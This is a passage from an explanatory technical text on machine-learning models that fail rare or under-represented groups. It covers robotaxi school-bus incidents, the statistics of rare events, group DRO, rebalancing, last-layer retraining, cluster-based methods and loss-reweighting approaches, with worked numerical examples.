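A driving system has to detect pedestrians to avoid them. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that standard detectors were less accurate on pedestrians with darker skin. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images and found that the main disparity was by age. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults.

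Some of that gap may arise because children are smaller and take up fewer pixels at the same distance, which makes them harder to detect, but this doesn't make them any safer. However, these were research detectors working from single camera images. Robotaxis usually also have laser and radar sensors and track a person over many moments, so the figures do not measure how often a robotaxi would fail to see a child.

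### School buses and closed roads

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) describes cases in which Waymo's robotaxis did not stop. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a recall the following month. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, incidents had also occurred in Austin, and Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

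On 6 November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. It reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

These facts show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it reduced it. Suppose there were 40 incidents in 10 million miles before an update and 60 in 60 million miles after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the update, even though the rate per mile fell by three-quarters. Outsiders cannot do this calculation because the total number of incidents is withheld from the public version of the filing. A lack of citations is also weak evidence, since a car gets one only if the police learn of the incident and act on it.

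A second recall in 2026 also involved an unusual scene, freeway construction. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. Roadworks are common nationally but vary greatly from site to site, which makes them a typical long-tail problem.

### Why miles driven say little about rare events

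Companies often support safety claims with the number of miles their cars have driven. For a rare scene, the number that matters is how many times the cars have met it. If a car handles $N$ such encounters without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

Suppose a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles. In a million miles it would meet 200, and even if it handled every one correctly, its true failure rate could still be 1.5%. If a scene occurs only once in a million miles, the robotaxi would meet it ten times in ten million miles, and even with a perfect record, its true failure rate could still be 26%.

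An average per mile can also make a serious weakness look minor. If a robotaxi met 200 school buses in a million miles and failed at one in 20, it would make ten such errors. That is only one error per 100,000 miles, but the risk would be concentrated on children who ride the bus every day.

Waymo's search for rare scenes kept only about 0.03% of the miles, and those scenes were of many different kinds, so little of the driving is informative about rare scenes. Software updates weaken the evidence further, because miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. Developers can stage or simulate rare scenes to get more encounters, but only those they have thought of.

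### Who meets the rare cases

In medicine, many of the inputs that models handle badly come from particular people, such as patients with dark skin or a rare disease. An unfamiliar X-ray machine is an exception, since it affects anyone who uses that clinic. In speech recognition, errors are tied even more closely to particular people, because an accent or speech impairment is present in almost every sentence they say. They can also encounter errors more often, since a person may have one chest X-ray in a decade but try to use a voice system several times a day.

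Rare driving scenes do not put everyone at equal risk. Any passenger can encounter a closed ramp, but the people in danger may be outside the car. Stopped school buses are rare scenes for the software, and the people crossing in front of them are mostly children, whom the research detectors also missed more often.

The fields also differ in how the models compare with people. Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin, but their gap was smaller than those of ModelDerm and DeepDerm, and radiologists' gaps were smaller than CheXzero's, so replacing the experts with these models would have increased the inequality. Researchers measure speech recognition errors against transcripts made by people, so human listeners had understood most of the words that the systems got wrong. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, but a fair comparison with robotaxis would require knowing how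 many stopped buses each had met, as well as how many each had passed.

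## How can training protect the worst-served group when groups are labelled?

When a developer knows which group each training example belongs to, they can try to improve accuracy for the worst-served group by rebalancing the data, minimising the worst group's loss directly, or retraining the last layer of a finished network. On benchmarks built around a spurious correlation, these methods often bring worst-group accuracy close to 90%, although careful tuning of ordinary training achieves part of that gain. On hospital records they have made little difference. They also cannot supply information about a group if the data lack it.

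### Rebalancing

The simplest remedy is to give every group the same total influence on training. In the Waterbirds dataset, each waterbird on land would count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Programs usually do this by drawing the same number of examples from every group for each training step, so the 56 waterbirds on land are repeated many times.

The alternative is to discard data. Sagawa and colleagues sort the training examples by group, keep all of the smallest group and a random subset of the same size from each other group, and train as usual on those examples. In Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

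Throwing away 95% of a dataset works surprisingly well. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is labelled data held back for choosing between models. One of their four datasets was CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data.

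| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Equal weight for groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Discarding to equal size | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Discarding was also the quickest method, taking 5 minutes for each pass through the data, compared with 33 for equal weights and 39 for ordinary training and group DRO. It was the least sensitive to training settings, too. Extra weight works only if something stops a large model from fitting every training example, whereas discarding changes which examples the model has to fit. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak safeguards against overfitting, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points with equal weights and 1.5 points with discarding.

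The 85.5% for ordinary training on Waterbirds is far above the 60.0% in the original experiment. The main difference is that Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 for group DRO. Switching from ordinary training to group DRO gained only 7 points. Group labels therefore helped more in choosing a model than in training one, which is good news for developers who can label only a small sample.

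### Group DRO, step by step

Rebalancing fixes the weights in advance. Group DRO changes them during training, according to which group is currently doing badly. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $q_g$ cannot be negative and add up to one. The program alternates between the two sides of this problem. It multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, rescales the weights so that they add up to one again, and then takes an ordinary training step with the new weights:

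$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta_q L_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g$$

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set the size of the steps.

A small example shows how group DRO behaves over two rounds. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, $\theta$. Group A supplies 90% of the data and has loss $\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$. Group B supplies the other 10% and has loss $(\theta - 1)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$. Ordinary training minimises $0.9\theta^2 + 0.1(\theta-1)^2$ and ends at $\theta = 0.1$, where A's loss is 0.01 and B's is 0.81. Group DRO can start from this $\theta$, with the groups' data shares (0.9 and 0.1) as the initial weights, and with $\eta_q = 1$ and $\eta_\theta = 0.5$.

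In the first round, A's weight becomes $0.9 \times e^{0.01} = 0.909$ and B's becomes $0.1 \times e^{0.81} = 0.225$. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.802 and 0.198. The weighted gradient is $0.802 \times 0.2 - 0.198 \times 1.8 = -0.196$, so $\theta$ rises by half of 0.196, to 0.198. A's loss is now 0.04 and B's is 0.64.

The second round starts from these losses. The weights become 0.689 and 0.311, the gradient is $-0.226$, and $\theta$ rises to 0.311. A's loss is 0.10 and B's is 0.47. If the rounds continue, $\theta$ approaches 0.5, where both losses are 0.25 and both weights are one half. B's loss has fallen by more than two-thirds, but the average loss over the whole population has risen from 0.09 to 0.25.

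Real programs do the same thing with small batches of examples and millions of parameters. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO took less than 5% longer than ordinary training. An earlier version trained only on whichever group had the highest loss at that moment, which they found unstable in some settings. Changing the group weights gradually avoids this, and they proved that for simple (convex) losses the method converges to the lowest possible worst-group loss.

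### Why regularisation mattered

With the usual settings, group DRO often helped little. It raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds, but by less than a point on MultiNLI and not at all on CelebA. Once a large network fits every training example, even the worst group's training loss is close to zero, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce, however badly the model does on new examples.

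Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. One form adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large parameter values. They raised $\lambda$ from its usual 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other form stops training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new images.

| | Waterbirds: ordinary, group DRO | CelebA: ordinary, group DRO |
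|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0%, 76.9% | 41.1%, 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3%, 84.6% | 37.8%, 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7%, 86.0% | 25.0%, 88.3% |
| Best settings for each | 63.7%, 91.4% | 47.8%, 88.9% |

With a strong penalty, the model can no longer fit every training example, so the group weights determine which group's examples it gets wrong. In Waterbirds, group DRO reached 97.5% accuracy on the worst group's training images, compared with 35.7% for ordinary training. The penalty also narrows the gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones, so much of that accuracy carried over.

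People tend to quote the rise from 21.3% to 84.6%, but it overstates the benefit because the penalty had ruined the ordinary model used as the baseline. The bottom row gives a fairer comparison, with a gain of 28 points on Waterbirds. Against Idrissi and colleagues' better-tuned ordinary model, the gain is only 1.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. On CelebA, the gain likewise shrinks from 41 points to 7. The evidence for group DRO is strongest on MultiNLI, where the gain is 10 or 11 points in both studies.

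Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is the exception because its shortcut is mild. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the sentence pairs, so the model needs the rest of the data to learn the task. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest would leave only 4% of the data. Group DRO can instead adjust how strongly it counters the shortcut according to the groups' losses.

Sagawa and colleagues refine this further by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, the earlier rough guide to the generalisation gap, to each group's training loss before comparing the groups. With $C = 2$, the setting that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the program keeps improving the small group after the raw losses are equal. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. With $C = 4$, the correction was too strong and the large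 groups did worse.

Protecting the worst-served group can lower average accuracy. With the best settings for each method, average accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.0% for ordinary training and 93.5% for group DRO. If new images came in the same proportions as the training images, the model trained with group DRO would make more than twice as many errors as the one trained the ordinary way.

### Which weights, and who chooses them

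In the example with two groups, the weights ended at one half each, so ordinary training on an equal mix of A and B would have reached the same answer. In *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, Słowik and Bottou (2022) prove that wherever group DRO settles, the loss on some fixed mixture of the groups has zero gradient. For convex losses, group DRO and ordinary training on that mixture therefore have the same solution. For non-convex losses, the point could be a maximum of the mixture's loss instead of a minimum, but Słowik and Bottou argue that this seldom matters for large networks. The theorem helps explain why plain rebalancing does so well, and it means that group DRO is in effect a search for good weights.

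Those weights depend on a judgement that the bare objective hides. Suppose a clinic's old camera takes blurred pictures, and the best possible model has a 30% error rate on them but 5% on everyone else's. Plain group DRO will look only at the blurred group. It can let the error rate for everyone else climb towards 30% in return for a tiny gain on the blurred pictures, since only the maximum counts. Słowik and Bottou therefore subtract an allowance $r_g$ for each group's difficulty:

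$$\min_\theta \max_g \left(L_g(\theta) - r_g\right)$$

If $r_g$ is the lowest loss that a model trained for group $g$ alone can reach, the method limits how much worse each group does because it shares a model with the others. But it then also allows the 30%. Słowik and Bottou recommend first training a separate model for each group and checking whether the results are acceptable. If they are not, there is no point in using DRO, and the developer should find out what is wrong with the data or the model.

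Słowik and Bottou illustrate the trade-off with a simple linear classifier. It classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly after ordinary training, and 83% and 82% after DRO. The minority gained 24 percentage points and the majority lost 14, so the total number of errors falls only if the minority makes up more than about 37% of cases. A more flexible model might have served both groups well. Słowik and Bottou warn against simply lowering accuracy for everyone to the level of the hardest group.

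### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer multiplies each learned feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose a positive score means "waterbird", and a photograph of a duck in a forest has a bird feature of $+1$ and a background feature of $-1$. If the weights are 1 for the bird and 1.5 for the background, the score is $-0.5$ and the answer is wrong. Changing the weights to 1.5 and 0.2 raises the score to $+1.3$, which corrects the answer without changing the features. Last-layer retraining, the repair that Hill and colleagues studied, changes only those weights.

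Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether ordinary networks already learn useful features of the birds. They replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. This raised the worst-group accuracy of a network trained on the usual Waterbirds mix from 73.8% to 93.7%, and that of a network trained without any mismatched birds from 38.4% to 94.0%. A network trained on birds without backgrounds reached 95.5%, so both networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as they could.

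These networks had an advantage because they had already trained on ImageNet photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pairs of pictures stacked one above the other. The bottom picture determined the correct label but was harder to classify. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, always matched the label in training. The networks relied entirely on the top picture and got 0% accuracy in the worst group. Retraining the last layer recovered high accuracy when the bottom picture showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When the top picture did not match the label in just 1% of the training pairs, retraining worked for cars and trucks too.

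The method trains a network in the ordinary way on all the data, then replaces its last layer with a new one fitted on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues took that set from the validation data, repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO's published results on the same datasets are 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%.

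That comparison slightly favours last-layer retraining, which learns from labelled validation images that group DRO uses only for choosing settings. The new layer needs images that the network has not trained on, because a network has usually fitted its own training images so well that they no longer show which features are reliable. Jo and colleagues retrained the last layer on training data and reached only 80.7% on CelebA. Still, a developer with a finished model and a small labelled sample can try last-layer retraining in minutes.

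A similar fix works for tables of data. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, started from TabPFN-3, a pretrained model that makes predictions for a new row by comparing it with labelled rows. They used group DRO, with groups estimated from the data, to train 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model) that control how much attention each labelled row gets. In a simulation, when the model made predictions for new cases from small groups, the median share of attention on rows from the same group was 23% before the adjustment and 56% after.

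### Spending a budget for new data

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) points out that this kind of repair is possible because, with a spurious correlation, a developer can help the small group by correcting the model's bias, without collecting more examples from that group. If the features themselves are missing, only new data will help. In the skin disease programs described earlier, for example, group DRO did not improve accuracy on dark skin, but further training on photographs that included dark skin did.

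A developer can use learning curves to make a first estimate of how to divide a limited data budget between groups. Suppose group A has 2,500 examples and an error rate of $5\% + 1/\sqrt{n_A}$, or 7%, group B has 400 examples and an error rate of $10\% + 1/\sqrt{n_B}$, or 15%, and the developer can afford 500 more examples. If the developer collects them in the existing proportions, B gets 69 and its error rate falls to 14.6%. An equal split lowers B's error rate to 13.9%, and giving B all 500 lowers it to 13.3%. Giving all 500 to A would lower A's error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. However, B's error rate will stay above 10% no matter how many examples the developer adds.

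When there is a spurious correlation, training data from one group can also affect accuracy on another. Adding images of landbirds on water helps a model recognise waterbirds on land, because the background becomes a less useful clue. Pan and colleagues, whose idealised classifier did well on many unequal mixes, use the same theory to guide data collection. They estimate how easily the model can tell apart the labels and the attributes, calculate how a small change in the mix would affect accuracy, and collect data that shifts the mix in the direction that raises accuracy fastest. That direction often does not lead straight to equal groups.

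They tested this on four datasets, starting from mixes where the two strategies disagreed most. For the same number of examples, the calculated direction improved accuracy fastest every time. Because of how they chose the starting mixes, the experiment shows how much the choice of strategy can matter, but not how much it usually does.

The same calculation can guide the repetition of existing examples. On one artificial bird dataset, repeating images until the groups were equal left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged at 36.6%, while repeating them towards the calculated mix raised it to 54.1%. The corresponding result for discarding images is hard to use because the reported worst-group accuracy for equal groups (83.7%) is higher than the reported average over the groups (77.7%), which is impossible. The method is also designed to improve the average over the groups rather than worst-group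 accuracy, and the calculation becomes unwieldy with many groups.

### Hospital records

Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks with a strong, known shortcut. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for the same gains in patient records. They predicted death in hospital, long stays and readmission for 212,140 patients at Stanford, and death in intensive care in two other databases. The groups were defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. They compared ordinary training on everyone with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing models by performance on their worst-performing group, and five versions of DRO.

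Training methods meant to protect the worst-served group rarely beat ordinary training, for that group or any other. Balanced sampling made predictions of the risk of death more accurate for Black patients. Some versions of DRO, applied to age groups, made predictions worse for younger patients.

This limits where the benchmark results apply but does not contradict them. Reweighting can help when the data support a better solution that minimizing the average loss misses. The Stanford records probably contained no dominant shortcut to remove, and the gaps between racial groups were already small, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.84. AUC varied more by age, from 0.73 to 0.89, but DRO did not close that gap either.

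The study could have missed modest gains. Black patients made up about 4% of the Stanford group and roughly 2% of them died, so the test data contained only about 40 deaths among them. Pfohl and colleagues also tested one attribute at a time, on large datasets, and note that the methods might help more when data is scarcer or the imbalance is more extreme. They recommend collecting data from more patients in the group concerned, or recording further information that makes the outcome easier to predict.

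### When the small group itself changes

Every method so far assumes that the small group's training examples are a fair sample of that group. Jo and colleagues broke this assumption by training on CelebA images in which no blond man wore glasses, then testing on blond men who did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the ordinary split to 59.8%, and last-layer retraining's fell from 80.7% to 50.3%.

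On Waterbirds the damage was slight. The only waterbirds on land were ducks and other waterfowl in training, and seabirds in testing. Last-layer retraining lost one point and group DRO appeared to gain one, but that gain came from three species that were mislabelled in the original data. After Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the ordinary split and 2.4 points lower on the changed one. So a change within the group can be disastrous or nearly harmless, and a developer whose data lack the new variety cannot measure which it will be.

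Their remedy is to train for small changes within each group as well as for changes in the groups' proportions. At each step, the program shifts an example's features in the direction that raises the loss most, up to a distance of $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, and trains on the shifted version. The limit for the smallest group in Waterbirds is about eight times the limit for the largest, because 56 photographs give little information about a group. With this method, the score on blond men with glasses rose to 72.1%, still 18 points below the score on the ordinary split. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method and tried it on financial data. Shifts of this kind can stand in for modest variation, but they can't replace photographs of men with glasses.

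### Mixing text and learning preferences

Group DRO can also be used for language models if the groups are sources of text, such as languages, websites or computer code. Sagawa and colleagues mention an earlier use of it to train generative models. The difficulty allowance is especially important here because some text is harder to predict, however good the model. Suppose the loss on news is 2.5 when the best attainable is 2.4, and the loss on recipes is 1.8 when the best attainable is 1.2. Plain group DRO would focus training on news because its loss is higher. With the allowance, it would focus on recipes, where the loss could fall by 0.6, compared with 0.1 for news.

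Searching for weights with a very large model takes a lot of compute. Słowik and Bottou's theorem suggests finding the weights with a small model, which takes less, and then training the large one in the ordinary way on that mixture. But the large model may do well on a source that the small one did poorly on, in which case the weights will be wrong for it.

After this first stage, developers usually train chatbots on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the preferred one comes out higher. If $r$ is the score, $y^+$ the preferred answer to a question $x$ and $y^-$ the rejected one, the loss for a group of people is

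$$L_g = -\mathbb{E}_g\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Averaging over everyone lets the largest group decide. Say 80% of people always prefer a short answer and 20% always prefer a detailed one. The average loss is lowest when the model gives the short answer an 80% chance of being preferred. A chatbot trained to get the highest score will then give short answers every time, and the minority's view will have no effect on what it does.

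Minimising the worst group's loss changes the 80% to 50%, the only value at which both groups have the same loss. The reward model then scores the two answers equally, so the majority's preference no longer overrides the minority's, but the chatbot learns nothing about what either group wants. When the groups want opposite answers to the same question, no set of weights can satisfy both. The model needs information about who is asking, just as the model in the earlier medical example needed the patient's age.

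Reweighting is more promising when the groups do not conflict. For example, speakers of a minority dialect may mostly ask different questions, or they may agree with everyone else about what makes a good answer but supply few of the comparisons. In either case, giving their comparisons more weight helps them and does little harm to others. A developer would still need the difficulty allowance, because if one small group of raters answers almost at random, its loss will stay high whatever the model learns, and plain group DRO would focus training on fitting that noise.

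## What can be done when the groups are not labelled?

Without group labels, a developer can search for groups on which the model fails, train the model to do better on the examples with the highest losses, or check its predictions for every group that can be defined from the recorded data. These methods can help a lot when the cause is a spurious correlation or a scarce label. They have done little for groups that are merely scarce in the training data, and nothing for kinds of input that are missing from it. Many still need group labels for a small sample.

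### Why the labels are missing

Groups often go unlabelled for legal or privacy reasons. European Union law generally forbids organisations to process data about ethnicity or health without explicit consent or another exception. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask credit card applicants about their race. Many online services never ask for such information, and some users would refuse to give it.

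Labels also cost money, especially if a radiologist has to supply them. Hospital records could supply some of them instead, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the details needed to define groups are often incomplete or unavailable in medical imaging.

Sometimes nobody knows which labels to collect, because it can be unclear in advance which groups need protection, as Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Even with complete records of age, sex and ethnicity, developers would miss a failure that depends on something else in the image.

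### Hidden groups in medical images

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied failures caused by hidden stratification, where one label covers several distinct kinds of case and nobody has recorded which is which. For example, "lung cancer" covers tumours that differ in density and position.

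They compared three ways of finding such groups. In the first, an expert lists the kinds of case in advance and labels the test set accordingly. For hip fractures, this showed that a model found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total but about a third of those the model missed. This approach can't reveal kinds of case the expert didn't think of.

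An expert can instead look through the model's errors for a pattern. A radiologist who did this for chest X-rays noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The researchers then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether the patient had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four out of five of these cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected the model's performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. But an expert can easily overlook a pattern that affects only a few images.

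The third option is to group the images automatically by the features the network has learned. In the collapsed-lung data, this produced one cluster with many errors, where 17% of the images showed drains, and one with few errors, where 84% did. An expert comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference.

It worked much less well on bone X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, compared with 0.91 for all abnormalities, but the disease appeared in similar shares of the high-error (12%) and low-error (8%) clusters. Only 60% of images with this disease were correctly labelled "abnormal", so wrong labels may explain part of the low AUC.

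### Training on clusters

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) turned clustering into a training method called GEORGE. It takes an ordinary trained network and uses its features to cluster the images within each label. It chooses the number of clusters automatically, then splits them further to find small clusters that the first round missed. GEORGE then trains a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keeps the version that performs best on its worst cluster.

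The reasoning is that a model's answer depends only on the features, so the model would be equally accurate on two kinds of image if they had the same distribution of features. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the features differ somewhat.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises the difficulty that training encourages networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the task, so their features may contain little trace of it. A difference large enough to cause errors may still be too small to form a separate cluster.

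GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. On CelebA, group DRO with the true labels reached 89.3%. Much of that shortfall is due to imprecise clusters. One cluster contained about 88% of the blond men, but they made up only about 14% of its images.

When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a network pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs, the purity of that cluster rose to 93% and worst-group accuracy to 87.3%. But the original features worked better on the other datasets. Choosing between them automatically is still an open problem, and a developer without group labels can't simply check which works better.

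Clusters can reveal that a model's overall score is too optimistic, even when training on them does not help. In a collection of skin lesion photographs, 48% of the benign images contained a coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. An ordinary model's AUC was 0.957 overall, but 0.922 when the benign lesions had no patch and 0.875 when they had needed a biopsy. In 70% of runs, GEORGE produced a cluster made up mostly of these biopsy cases, which the researchers had not labelled in advance. Training on the clusters left the AUC for the biopsy cases at 0.876, and group DRO with true labels left it at 0.875.

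### Can people interpret what the computer finds?

Programs that search for failing subsets usually produce a set of images, called a slice. Someone then has to work out what the images have in common. A developer who concludes that a car's detector misses stop signs in snow can collect more pictures of snow or delay the launch in cold regions, but that effort is wasted if the conclusion is wrong.

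Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people reach the right conclusion. They ran two such programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, on a model that detects everyday objects. Fifteen participants looked at slices and, for comparison, random sets of the model's errors, and described where they thought the model did badly.

The researchers checked 180 of these descriptions on other images. For each description, they found up to 40 matching photographs and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on typical photographs of the same object. Participants were more likely to be right when they had seen slices from the two programs than random errors, but they were still sometimes wrong, and different people often drew different conclusions from the same slice.

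A description that fitted more of the images in a slice was not significantly more likely to be correct. To see how this can happen, suppose a detector misses 30% of stop signs in all weathers, and most of the photographs were taken in snow. Most of the missed signs will be in snow, so "stop signs in snow" will describe the errors well, even though snow makes no difference to the detector. Only a test that also includes the signs it detected correctly can show this.

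### Training on the highest losses

Hashimoto and colleagues skip the search for groups. Their method is a form of DRO that protects against every distribution close to the training distribution $P$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\,D(Q\Vert P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)], \qquad D(Q\Vert P)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\right)^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is an example, $Q$ is a reweighted version of the data, and $D$ measures how far the new weights are from the original ones. The limit $r$ depends on the smallest group that the developer wants to protect. If that group's share is $\alpha_{\min}$, then

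$$r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\right)^2$$

guarantees that no group of at least that size has an expected loss above the worst-case loss. Nobody has to know which groups exist.

To see why, take a group that makes up 10% of the data, for which $r = 81$. Multiplying its members' weights by ten and setting all other weights to zero leaves only that group. The distance $D$ for this change is $0.1 \times 9^2 + 0.9 \times 1^2 = 9$, which is within the limit. The worst-case loss is the highest loss over all reweightings within the limit, including this one, so it is at least as high as the group's own loss.

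In practice, the training algorithm sets a cut-off $\eta$ and minimises the average of $(\ell - \eta)^2$ over the examples whose loss $\ell$ is above it. Examples below the cut-off have no weight in training, and the others have weight proportional to $\ell - \eta$. With a cut-off of 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.4 has no weight, and an example with a loss of 1.5 has five times the weight of one with a loss of 0.7.

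The guarantee can be very loose. Suppose a tenth of all examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. The worst-case loss is then 1, because a reweighting can put all the weight on that tenth. This is the correct figure if those examples make up one group. But if they are spread evenly over all groups, every group's loss is only 0.1, and the method will still prioritise them as if they were a group.

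Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people for whom the model has the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have historically suffered discrimination.

### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues were also concerned about what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on data from its users. People who get poor results may stop using the service, which leaves less data about people like them. If $N_k$ is the number of users in group $k$, $R_k$ the group's expected loss, $\nu(R_k)$ the share who stay and $b_k$ the number of newcomers, then in each round

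$$N_k \leftarrow N_k\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 new users per round, and the share of each group that leaves per round equals the model's error rate for that group. With error rates of 10% and 30%, the groups settle at 10,000 and about 3,300 users, so the second group supplies a quarter of the data. If retraining on this data changes the error rates to 5% and 40%, the groups move towards 20,000 and 2,500 users, and the second group's share falls to 11%.

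Starting from equality does not always prevent this. Suppose one group wants a setting of −1, the other wants +1, and each person's loss is the distance between the setting and what they want. If the groups are the same size, a setting of 0 gives the same average loss as any other setting between −1 and +1. If one group has a single extra user, the average loss is lowest at exactly the setting that group wants.

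In one simulation, two groups started with equal size and similar accuracy. Under ordinary training, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs, but with distributionally robust optimization (DRO) it stayed at about 80%.

The researchers also tested autocomplete systems for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They recruited 1,000 people to retype tweets with the systems and asked whether they would keep using them. In simulations based on the answers, DRO raised median satisfaction with autocomplete for African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English tweets.

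That is good evidence that better service affects people's willingness to stay. It is weaker evidence for the downward spiral, because the researchers did not follow real users over time. They also assigned tweets to participants regardless of the participants' own dialect.

### Neglected people and wrong labels look alike

The main objection to focusing training on high-loss examples is that mislabelled examples also have high losses. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples includes 200 from a neglected group, and the model gets 40% of those wrong. If 3% of the other 9,800 are mislabelled and the model predicts their true labels, the high-loss examples will include 80 from the neglected group and 294 that are mislabelled. Giving them all extra weight mostly trains the model to repeat labelling mistakes.

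Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could create examples that resemble a neglected minority, and they leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

One option is to discard the examples with the highest losses before giving extra weight to the rest. This removes many labelling mistakes, but it may also remove a small group that the model always gets wrong. Checking the labels of high-loss examples by hand is safer but takes more work.

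Another response is to protect only groups with some structure, such as the clusters that GEORGE uses. Randomly mislabelled images are probably less likely to form a cluster than images of the same kind. But systematic mistakes can still form one. If a clinic mislabels every picture of a certain rash, those pictures will look like a group that the model performs badly on.

### Learning from a first model's errors

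Two-stage methods use one model's mistakes to train another. The best known is Just Train Twice (JTT). The developer trains a first model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. The first stage has to be short because a large network eventually fits every training example, leaving no mistakes to collect.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well the mistakes pick out the right examples. Let $\rho$ be the share of images in which the background matches the bird, and $\epsilon$ the chance that the first model gives a different answer from the one the background suggests. The share of mismatched images among the first model's mistakes is then

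$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

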